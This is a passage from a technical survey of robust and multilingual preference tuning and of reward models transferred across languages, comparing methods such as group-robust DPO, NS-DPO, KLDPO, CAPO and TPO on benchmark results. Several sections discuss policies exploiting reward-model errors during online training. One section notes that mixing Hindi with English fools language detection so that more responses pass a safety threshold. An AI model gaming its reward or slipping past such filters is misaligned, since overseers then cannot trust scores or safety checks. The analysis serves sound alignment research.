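where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$. They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation of group relative policy optimisation, so "group-robust DPO" is clearer. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it according to the group's accumulated loss.

In the pooled example, if the prompt doesn't reveal the group, this objective leads to a reward gap of zero. B's loss falls from 1.06 to 0.69, while A's rises from 0.51 to 0.69. The groups now have equal losses, but the model has learned no preference between the responses.

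Ramesh and colleagues avoid such compromises by adding the group's name or description to the prompt. The method then mainly helps groups whose data are scarce or hard to learn. However, a high loss can also mean that a group's members disagree. In the example, B's loss is 0.61 and A's is 0.50 even with a perfect fit, so the objective keeps favouring B after the model has learned everything it can about B's preferences.

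The convergence guarantee covers convex losses, which include the DPO loss when training changes only the model's final layer. The worst group's loss then approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training steps. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, giving more weight to pairs from small groups provided much of the benefit of the worst-case objective without using it.

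The researchers also tested regional differences by training Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They applied the group-robust objective to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. Compared with ordinary IPO, the robust version improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. But the responses were multiple-choice answers, and the preferred one was always the country's most common answer, so minority opinions within a country had no influence.

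Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective can reduce average performance, and they offer a parameter that trades off worst-case and average performance. They expect little benefit when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

Shirali and colleagues object to a related approach that maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave the judgements unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. Group-robust DPO compares losses, which don't change when a constant is added to the rewards, so this objection does not apply to its training loss.

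Yao and colleagues instead aim to reproduce a group's range of opinions. Their model first produces a token that stands for an opinion, with probabilities matched to the group's survey answers, and then writes a response that expresses that opinion. It matched the opinion distributions of the three countries more closely than DPO did. In the pooled example, such a model would give response 1 about three times in four. A member of group B would still usually receive the response that most of B rejects, unless the prompt revealed the member's group.

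### Discounting older judgements

Son and colleagues call their method of giving old judgements less weight non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a discount that depends on the pair's age:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the reward margin of pair $i$, $t_i$ is the date of the judgement and $T$ is the present. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a pair loses half its weight every 14 time steps, and 100 steps of data carry about as much total weight as 20 undiscounted steps.

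The guarantee assumes a log-linear policy, a known limit on total drift, some data from every time step, and a reference model that covers the relevant kinds of response. The bound on lost reward shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard bounds for unchanging rewards shrink as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving them takes only four times as much.

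Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2 7B with preferences that changed over time. In one experiment, they gradually shifted the preferences from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 steps. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for DPO. The opinions came from real countries, but the drift was simulated, and the users' language was not a factor.

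Adding the time step of each judgement to the prompt hardly improved ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that the test date never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate. A language that appears throughout training should be easier to use as a signal, but the result suggests that a model may not use context even when it is in the prompt.

When preferences did not drift, NS-DPO matched DPO, so discounting did not visibly hurt performance in that test. The experiments with drift measure accuracy only on the final preferences, so they don't show how well the model still predicts American preferences after moving towards German ones. That matters to a developer who wants to serve both countries.

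### Preparing for an unknown shift

A developer may know neither the groups nor the direction of change. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore minimise the worst loss over every data distribution $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

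Here $z$ is a labelled pair and $\ell$ is its DPO loss. Two choices of the distance $D$ give two methods. Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO) uses KL divergence. In practice, it weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, so pairs with a higher loss count more, and a lower temperature $\tau$ makes the weighting more extreme. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Its practical version adds a penalty when small changes to the input would greatly change the loss.

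In the pooled example, KLDPO at $\tau = 1$ gives more weight to the 25% of judgements that favour response 2 and reduces the learned gap from 1.10 to 0.55. Lower temperatures bring the gap closer to zero, but no temperature makes it negative. The method can make the model less confident in the majority's preference, but cannot teach it B's preference. It would have the same effect if the 25% were random labelling errors.

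The theory assumes log-linear policies and training data that cover all the relevant differences between responses. Under these assumptions, the parameters of both methods approach their robust optimum at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close the gap. The guarantee applies to distributions within the chosen distance, and nobody has measured whether a new language falls within it.

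Xu and colleagues mention geography and linguistic patterns as reasons for the work, but their experiments only simulate shifts by changing the reward. For example, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then moved the test preferences towards anger. DPO did worse as the test preferences moved away from those in training, while both robust methods stayed stable.

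They also tuned Llama models on general preference data and tested them on standard benchmarks. On the 3-billion-parameter model, KLDPO scored 0.74 for following instructions, against 0.55 for DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored at most 0.36 on a multi-step reasoning test, against DPO's 0.44. These tests measure general abilities, so they provide little evidence of how well either method serves users with different preferences.

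Training for the worst case can be too conservative if everything is allowed to change at once. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) is less conservative because it allows only the preference labels to change. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, set separate limits on changes in the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences. They assume that up to a fraction $\rho$ of preference labels could flip. The best reward margin for a pair is then $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, or 2.94 at $\rho = 5\%$, whereas ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

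Jian and Yang compared the methods on text labelled with emotions. They formed groups by clustering similar examples, replaced words in prompts with synonyms and changed the reward behind the labels. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each tuned model ranked correctly.

| Model and method | No shift | Preference shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, DPO | 86.9 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
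| Qwen2.5 0.5B, WDPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, group-robust | 84.9 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | 88.8 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WDPO | 87.5 | 85.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, group-robust | 89.0 | 86.9 | 87.5 |

On Qwen, WDPO was 2.0 points less accurate than DPO without a shift and 1.6 points more accurate when all three shifts occurred. On Llama, it was less accurate than DPO in every condition. Group-robust training made little difference on Llama and was slightly worse than DPO on Qwen. TPO, which combines all three protections, had the highest average accuracy throughout. It lost no accuracy on Qwen's unshifted data, where it scored 87.0.

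These shifts are much milder than a change of language. Jian and Yang also keep the distribution of responses fixed, because the training pairs are fixed, so TPO has no explicit protection against a shift in responses. That shift may be the larger part of a change of language, since LeVine and colleagues found that translating the responses reduced a reward model's accuracy more than translating the prompts did.

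### Weighting multilingual pairs by confidence

Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal designed their method for several languages from the start. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, argue that DPO handles multilingual pairs unevenly because the number of tokens needed for the same sentence varies by language. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have log-probabilities of −48 and −55 in one language. In another, which needs twice as many tokens, they might be −96 and −110. The difference doubles from 7 to 14, but the ratio stays at 0.87. Confidence-aware preference optimisation (CAPO) adds this ratio to the loss and drops the reference model:

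$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta(\ell_c-\ell_r)+\alpha\,\frac{\ell_c}{\ell_r}\right)$$

Here $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. Because log-probabilities are negative, the ratio in the published formula falls as the model favours the chosen response more strongly, although Pokharel and colleagues describe it as a measure of confidence that grows. For example, if $\ell_c$ rises from −48 to −40 and $\ell_r$ stays fixed, the ratio falls from 0.87 to 0.73. With the published settings, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new term outweighs the rest whenever $\ell_r$ is above −20, and the loss then pushes the chosen response's probability down. Unless the code differs from the formula, something other than this measure of confidence must explain CAPO's results.

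The ratio also explains part of CAPO's lower training loss, which the researchers present as a sign of stability. When both responses are equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the loss is already 0.13, compared with 0.69 for DPO at the start of training.

The data consist of 800 translation pairs, 100 each from English into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. In each pair, the rejected response is a machine translation and the chosen one is a human correction of it. These labels record corrections, not differences in taste between communities. Some pairs contain no correction, such as a German example the researchers print in which the two texts are identical.

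Llama 3.1 8B ranked the chosen response above the rejected one 16% more often on average when tuned with CAPO than with DPO, with gains in every language except English. However, the test favours CAPO because it compares raw log-probabilities, while DPO trains the change in log-probability relative to the reference model.

Scores for open-ended answers are more informative. GPT-4 Turbo rated answers in seven languages on a scale of 1 to 10, giving CAPO an average of 7.40, DPO 7.09 and the original model 7.03. CAPO's gain over the original model was largest in Chinese, where the score rose from 6.55 to 7.62. In English, CAPO scored 8.08, DPO 8.12 and the original model 7.83. In German, CAPO scored 7.07, below the original model's 7.43. With 80 prompts per language, small differences could be due to chance. CAPO has no theoretical guarantee, and the experiments do not test it on groups with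 conflicting preferences.

### Which training objectives generalise

The methods above mostly modify DPO, but the choice between DPO and other standard objectives may also affect how well training carries over. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used English data to compare five objectives when the subject or style of the text changed between training and testing. In the hardest test, they trained on summaries of informal Reddit posts and tested on news articles. The table shows how often a judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summary to the human reference after training on Reddit data alone.

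| Objective | Reddit | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, and KTO trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. Both are offline, like DPO, while PPO and GRPO (here meaning group relative policy optimisation) are online.

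GRPO and DPO performed almost equally on news, but GRPO did much worse on Reddit, the training domain. The difference between its scores on the two domains was therefore only about a tenth of DPO's, from which Karouzos and colleagues conclude that GRPO avoids specialising too much in the training domain. But someone who wanted news summaries would have had little reason to choose GRPO over DPO. The pattern also reversed on another model, OLMo 3 7B, where the difference was 1.0 points for DPO and 8.3 for GRPO.

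The objectives differed less when the researchers trained on answers to engineering questions and tested on cooking questions. Most models did about as well in both domains, but the judge may have missed answers whose style didn't suit the question. Models trained on engineering answers sometimes treated cooking as an engineering problem, and the judge still rated their answers as helpful. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, DPO's win rate on cooking fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. Multilingual tests could have the same weakness if a judge rewards fluent answers without checking whether they suit local customs.

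Data from the new domain helped much more than changing the objective. The researchers had a larger model answer the target prompts, then paired its answers as the chosen responses with the original human references as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the news win rate from 58.1% to 78.5%, and training on only a tenth of them gave 77.1%. When the larger model answered Reddit prompts instead, the rate reached only 62.9%, so most of the improvement came from the domain of the data rather than the larger model's general quality. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's news summaries reached 83.4%, so the gain did not depend on preference optimisation.

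However, DPO's summaries were less varied when it used the synthetic news pairs. On a measure of how much the meaning of repeated samples varied, it scored under 0.1 with those pairs and 0.24 with the original Reddit pairs. About 10% of the summaries it produced after training on the synthetic pairs followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with the synthetic data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25.

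## Reward models outside their training languages

A reward model trained on English preference pairs will also score a response in Hindi or Korean, because the language model it is built on has usually learned from text in many languages. Two separate properties determine whether that score is useful. The reward model ranks correctly in a language if it scores better responses above worse ones. It is calibrated across languages if it gives equally good responses the same score in each language.

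Suppose a reward model scores a good and a poor answer to one question, with the same content in English and Hindi:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 5 |
| Poor answer | −2 | 2 |

The reward model ranks the answers correctly in both languages, so the 4-point gap does no harm when a developer builds each preference pair within one language, as in the earlier Danish example. But if the developer pools the answers, the poor Hindi answer scores higher than the good English one. A filter that accepts every answer scoring above zero keeps both Hindi answers but only the good English one. Pooled comparisons and fixed thresholds therefore need calibration as well as correct ranking.

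Subtracting 4 from every Hindi score would solve both problems in this example. If the poor Hindi answer scored 5 and the good one 2, no constant would help, because the poor answer would still score higher.

### Transfer between well-resourced languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models in one language and used them to improve a model's output in another. They had human ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and human comparisons of chatbot answers in English, Spanish and Russian. They used the reward models for reinforcement learning, on summaries only, and for best-of-n, which samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt in the same language, so the reward model only has to rank them correctly.

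For some language pairs, human judges preferred the new responses to those of the original fine-tuned model more than 70% of the time. Across all 30 pairings of different languages in summarisation, best-of-n had an average win rate of 58.8%, as judged by Google's PaLM 2-L, where 50% means no improvement. Machine-translating the ratings and training a new reward model in the target language gave 57.5%.

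A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks of its training language, such as giving higher scores to certain words, which a policy writing in that language can exploit. A policy writing in another language rarely produces those words. The evidence for this is slight, because a simple model based on word counts explained 65% of the variance in rewards when the reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in others.

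These reward models were not very accurate. In dialogue, some ranked responses less accurately than a rule based only on length. Part of the reason is that people also disagree about which response is better. Two human raters of the English summaries agreed 63% of the time. A reward model's accuracy in the target language was only weakly related to how much it improved the output there, with a rank correlation of 0.1. All the languages were fairly well resourced.

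Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared English preference data with translations of it. They machine-translated 86,000 English pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese and trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. They tested these on translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. The English reward model beat the one trained in the test language in all eight comparisons. The researchers put the average gain at 3 to 4%. Their detailed results give 4.8 percentage points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen, and the gain varied greatly by category:

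| Category | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Chat-Hard (pairs designed to mislead) | +3.4 | +0.4 |
| Safety | +1.6 | +3.3 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | +14.0 | +9.4 |

Without the reasoning category, the average advantage falls to 1.7 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. In Chinese chat, the English reward models were 14.0 and 11.1 points less accurate than the Chinese ones.

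Machine translation may have damaged the mathematics and code in the training pairs, which would explain why English helped most there. The comparison also did not test preference data from native speakers, since every target-language pair was a translation. Scale also matters, since the average English advantage was only 0.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

Hong and colleagues offer a different explanation, that English training disturbs the base model least. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and collected the final hidden state, a vector that represents the text, for each version. They arranged the five vectors in a matrix and calculated the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values. A share near 1 means the vectors are almost parallel, so the model hardly distinguishes the languages. The English reward models stayed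 closest to the base model on this measure, while the Korean ones moved furthest towards 1. The shift was larger for Llama, which also lost more accuracy from target-language training. However, noisy translated data could have caused both the shift and the lost accuracy.

The English reward models were also useful for training. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to generate four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and ran DPO separately in each language. In Spanish, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by 9.3 points. Pairs chosen by the English reward model worked better than pairs chosen by the target-language model in three languages and equally well in Chinese.

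### Where the ranking breaks down

An English reward model can outperform the alternatives and still misrank many pairs in other languages. Hong and colleagues' English-trained Llama model ranked 90.0% of pairs correctly in English, 79.3% in Spanish and 70.2% in Chinese, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a broader test, which translated RewardBench into 23 languages, with about 2,870 pairs in each, and covered about two dozen models. Reward models that output a score, and models whose implicit DPO rewards served as scores, did more than 8% worse on average in these languages than in English. Language models prompted to choose between two responses did 3% worse. The table shows accuracy in three languages for four of the models.

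| Model | Portuguese | Hindi | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| URM, reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| BTRM, reward model based on Qwen2 7B | 75.5 | 60.9 | 70.3 |
| Tülu 2.5, reward model based on Llama 2 13B | 75.2 | 56.3 | 57.2 |

The three reward models perform almost equally well in Portuguese but very differently in Hindi and Hebrew. Tülu's base model is the oldest and had little training in languages other than English. BTRM is weaker in Hindi than in Hebrew, while URM is weaker in Hebrew, so a language's number of speakers or amount of online text alone is not enough to predict how well a particular reward model will work in it.

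Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on average in chat and in safety but by only 2.3 in reasoning. URM lost 20.8 points in chat. Reasoning accuracy may have fallen less because a wrong sum remains wrong in translation, whereas two chat answers may differ mainly in tone and detail.

M-RewardBench mostly covers widely spoken languages with a substantial online presence. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two open reward models on four Indian languages with much less text (Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia). They translated three English preference datasets and checked the translations by hand. Across the 24 combinations of model, language and dataset, accuracy averaged 52.7% and ranged from 43.8% to 62.5%. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, the larger reward model scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi,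 but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45 against −3.64).

The accuracy of this larger model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, also varies widely by language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured its accuracy on translated safety pairs at 93% in English, 87% in Ukrainian and 85% in Hindi. On a different set of safety pairs, Ghosal and colleagues measured 62.5% in Odia, 54.3% in Bodo and 43.8% in Santali. The datasets are not equally hard, but the gap is large enough that findings of good transfer and findings of unreliability can both be true of the same reward model.

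Poor translation cannot explain all of the failure in these languages. Ghosal and colleagues raised average accuracy from 52.7% to 65.0% by adding examples to the prompt, so the translated responses must have kept some of the difference between good and bad answers. Their method, RELIC, retrieves examples of good and bad answers from better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and places them before the text to be scored. It still needs some labelled examples in the target language to train the retriever. Accuracy on HH-RLHF, one of the three datasets, reached 66%. That may be near the ceiling, because people agreed with one another 63% of the time in the research behind that dataset, according to a figure cited by Wu and colleagues.

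Newer base models have narrowed the gap in better-resourced languages. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 examples in 72 languages to train judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table compares their 14-billion-parameter judge with its base model and with R3, a similar judge trained only on English.

| Judge | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
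|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no judge training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| R3, English training | 91.0 | 88.1 | 72.7 |
| mR3, training in 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 74.1 |

The untrained model was only 1.2 points less accurate on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, than in English. Multilingual training added less than a point on M-RewardBench, so most of the progress since 2024 seems to have come from the base model. Training helped a weaker base more, raising the M-RewardBench accuracy of an older 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 68.5% to 87.1%.

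In 2026, Zhang and colleagues similarly reported that CROCO's English-trained reward model, based on Qwen3 8B, beat all the models in the original M-RewardBench study. But M-RewardBench contains none of the four languages in which Ghosal and colleagues found near-random scores, so it cannot show whether newer models have solved that problem.

### What a translated benchmark can show

The labels in a translated benchmark, like those in translated training data, record preferences about the English text. High accuracy shows that a reward model still predicts those preferences after translation, but it is weaker evidence of what speakers of the other language would choose.

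Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to judge a sample of their answer pairs. Before the researchers refined the data, these annotators agreed with the English labels 80.0% of the time in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian. Afterwards, agreement was between 94% and 98%. Some of this improvement came from removing bad translations and prompts that only make sense in English, such as requests for rhymes. But most of the disagreements came from safety questions where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the category was meant to test. This is reasonable for a safety benchmark, but the final agreement partly reflects a shared rule rather than the annotators' independent preferences.

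Translation quality affects the scores as well. When Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate instead of a weaker open system, accuracy rose by 1 to 3%. A low score in a language can therefore be partly due to poor translation.

All three judges in the table above scored about 15 points lower on IndoPref, which tests Indonesian preferences, than on M-RewardBench. This suggests that translated benchmarks may overstate performance, although IndoPref's pairs may instead be closer in quality or have noisier labels. The human evaluations of Wu and colleagues are better evidence that transfer helps real users, because native or advanced speakers judged the final responses. However, they covered only a few language pairs, with 100 to 250 examples each.

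### The same answer with different scores

Reward models can rank responses accurately and still be poorly calibrated across languages. Zhou and colleagues gave four reward models and four language-model judges the same content in English and 22 other languages, mostly from M-RewardBench. On chat and safety pairs, the reward models' average accuracy was between 83% and 91%. Their scores still differed widely between languages, and languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward was −0.81. Greek scored highest and English lowest.

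To show the practical effect, the researchers set one threshold for all languages at the median score for each model and category. In the safety category, 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones passed the threshold with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly ranked the answer that challenged the premise above the one that accepted it. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

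Zhou and colleagues suggest that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. Average reward was higher in languages whose text the base model predicted less well. However, language still helped to predict the score after the researchers controlled for predictability, and in chat the pattern mostly reversed within a language, with less predictable responses scoring lower.

The scores come only from the worse response in each pair, so they could also be higher in a language because the reward model separates good and poor answers less there. For example, if a model gives good and poor answers 3 and −3 in English but 1 and −1 in Ukrainian, its average score is the same in both languages, but the poor answers score higher in Ukrainian. Scoring the better responses too would distinguish this explanation from a general rise in scores. Translation errors may also contribute. Zhou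 and colleagues describe the texts as professional translations, but Gureja and colleagues made them with Google Translate.

Whatever causes scores to differ between languages, a single threshold would let more bad answers through in some languages than in others. Correcting each language's scores by a constant reduced the difference in acceptance rates by 61% on average. The rest remained partly because the spread of scores also differs between languages.

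Correcting for each language also requires software to identify the language, and users can make it fail by mixing two languages. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English text, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the lower English threshold to this text raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

In RLHF, a poorly calibrated reward model could also reward a policy for answering in the wrong language, as in the Danish example. Zhou and colleagues raise this risk but did not train a policy to test it.

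### Why hard optimisation is riskier

Training and best-of-n sampling both favour responses with high reward-model scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The less accurate the reward model, the larger the share of overrated responses among the top scorers.

Suppose a developer samples 64 responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If response quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, that response's score will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, however accurate the reward model is. A developer who tracks only the reward would therefore see the same improvement from an accurate model as from an inaccurate one. The response's true quality, however, will be about 2.2 standard deviations above average if the reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly, 1.4 if it ranks 70% correctly,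 and 0.2 if it ranks 53% correctly, which is close to the average that Ghosal and colleagues found.

In this calculation, a weak reward model's errors are random, so they waste effort but do no harm. Systematic errors are more dangerous. In the Bodo example, the unsafe answer scored 1.19 points above the safe one. Under the RLHF objective, that gap multiplies the odds of the unsafe answer relative to the safe one by 3.3 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 147,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the KL penalty, which lets the policy move further towards answers the reward model overrates.

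Online training adds to the risk because the policy keeps producing new responses, which can exploit reward model errors that no fixed dataset contains. A multilingual run by Dang and colleagues, for instance, got worse during online training. *Mending the Holes* (2026), on reinforcement learning for translation, notes that imperfect translations can receive inflated scores from neural quality metrics, so it also uses human judges. The judges preferred the trained model's English-to-Kannada translations to the original model's in 51% of cases and called 39% ties.

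Optimising hard against a reward model does not always make the policy worse. Wu and colleagues found no clear relationship between a policy's win rate and how far it had moved from the original model, and they saw no sign of over-optimisation. But they worked with better-resourced languages and checked the results with human judges.

Benchmark accuracy helps identify weak reward models, but it does not reliably identify the best one for training. Anugraha and colleagues used each of two judges to label pairs for DPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their own judge was about 10 points more accurate than Nvidia's multilingual Nemotron judge on MM-Eval, a benchmark in 18 languages. Yet the model trained with Nemotron's labels had a win rate of 47.0% over 23 languages, compared with 45.2% for the model trained with their own judge's labels and 39.1% before tuning. The model trained with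 their own judge's labels did better on tests of regional knowledge and mathematics.

### Language models as judges

Most of the win rates in this research come from language models acting as judges, which have the same two weaknesses as reward models. Fu and Liu (2025), as summarised by Zhou and colleagues, found that multilingual judges often changed their verdicts when the same material appeared in another language, especially a low-resource one. On M-RewardBench, the most accurate judges were not always the most consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but changed its choice between languages more often.

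Judges also rate the same content differently depending on its language. In the main tests by Zhou and colleagues, the four judges gave Hindi responses an average of 3.71 on a scale of 1 to 5, and Italian ones 3.20. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B, showed the same pattern. With a single threshold, their acceptance rates for safety responses differed between languages by up to 19.6 and 32.7 percentage points, respectively. Ratings in different languages are therefore hard to compare. For example, the CAPO-tuned model's lower ratings in German than in English do not show that its German answers were worse. Comparing CAPO with DPO within German avoids this problem.

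Anugraha and colleagues found that judges did best when both the instructions and the reasoning were in English, whatever the language of the responses. Training helped most when judges reasoned in the target language, and they then outperformed untrained judges reasoning in English.

In well-resourced languages, language models used as judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In summarisation tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 69% of the time in English and 62% in Spanish, and PaLM 2-L agreed with them 65% and 66% of the time. Two human judges agreed with each other 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish.

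A less accurate judge makes real gains look smaller, even when its errors are random. Suppose a tuned model's responses are better on 70% of prompts in each of two languages. The measured win rate would be 66% with a judge that is right 90% of the time, and 54% with one that is right 60% of the time. A small measured gain in a low-resource language may therefore reflect an inaccurate judge, a small improvement or both.

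## Whether gains in response quality carry over

Developers can improve a model's answers in a language without collecting judgements from its speakers. They can tune the policy in other languages and rely on the improvement carrying over, or tune it in the target language using a reward model trained on English judgements to select the better responses. In the second method, only the judgements need to transfer between languages. Experiments on general helpfulness have tested both methods, mostly on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and with language models as judges.

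### One, five or 23 languages

Dang and colleagues started from Aya 23 8B, an open model from Cohere that had gone through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but had no preference tuning. They call a language "unseen" if it was missing from the preference data, even though the earlier training covered all 23 languages.

They prepared four sets of prompts:

- 50,000 in English
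- 10,000 each in English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese
- about 2,200 in each of the 23 languages, again 50,000 in total
- 10,000 in each of the 23 languages, or 230,000 in total

They trained on each set twice, once offline with DPO and once online with RLOO. DPO used pairs of responses written by Cohere's two Command models, and RLOO used the reward model that had labelled those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's responses with the original model's on 200 prompts per language, chosen to avoid cultural references. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points.

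| Training prompts | Languages tested | DPO | Online (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 22 unseen | +2.0 | +7.3 |
| Five languages, 50,000 | 18 unseen | +3.8 | +19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | all 23 | +9.9 | +16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | all 23 | +11.2 | +16.4 |

The smallest gain, +2.0 for DPO on English pairs, may be due to chance. With 200 prompts in each of 22 languages, the standard error would be about 1.4 points if all 4,400 comparisons were independent, and it is probably larger because the same 200 prompts were translated into each language. The online gains are much less likely to be due to chance.

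After online training on five languages, the unseen languages had improved about as much as the trained ones. The published averages imply a margin of roughly +16 for the trained languages, and the difference from the +19.4 for unseen languages could be due to chance. The English set and the five-language set were the same size, so the extra gain over English-only training came from the mix of languages, not from more data. A better reward signal is unlikely to explain the gain, since reward models tend to be most accurate in English.

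Training on 23 languages instead of five brought no further gain on open-ended prompts in the online runs, but it raised the win rate on news summaries in 15 languages from 65.1% to 70.7%. With DPO, the average over all 23 languages was +9.9 when every language had its own preference pairs, compared with +4.7 for the five-language set.

Preference tuning improved the models' responses but brought no clear gain on knowledge or mathematics tests. On a multilingual knowledge test, the original model scored 48.2, the DPO model 48.5 and the online model 48.0. On school-level mathematics problems, they scored 36.6, 36.1 and 35.1 respectively.

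The online run on 230,000 prompts deteriorated after half an epoch, so the table shows its best checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, and that more languages and prompts created more opportunities to do so. Training length could also explain the decline. Half an epoch of this run was 115,000 prompts, while the other runs stopped after two passes through 50,000, or 100,000 in all, and may have ended before they could deteriorate.

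Preference data from other languages can also prepare a model for a language that has only a few pairs of its own. Lin and colleagues treat each language $\tau$ as a separate task and look for starting parameters $\omega$ from which one training step of size $\alpha$ already works well:

$$\min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\omega;\tau);\,\tau\big)\Big]$$

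For each language, the algorithm takes a trial step on one batch of pairs, measures the loss on a fresh batch, and adjusts the starting point to reduce that loss. The loss can be a reward model's or DPO's. With 100 pairs in the target language, models of 270 million and 7 billion parameters had win rates up to 33.4% better than those from ordinary training, the largest gain among several languages and baselines.

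### Translation, where experts can count the errors

In machine translation, professionals can mark individual mistakes, which gives firmer evidence than a language model's overall judgement. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, tuned a 500-million-parameter model that translates from English into 30 languages. They used only five target languages for tuning: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

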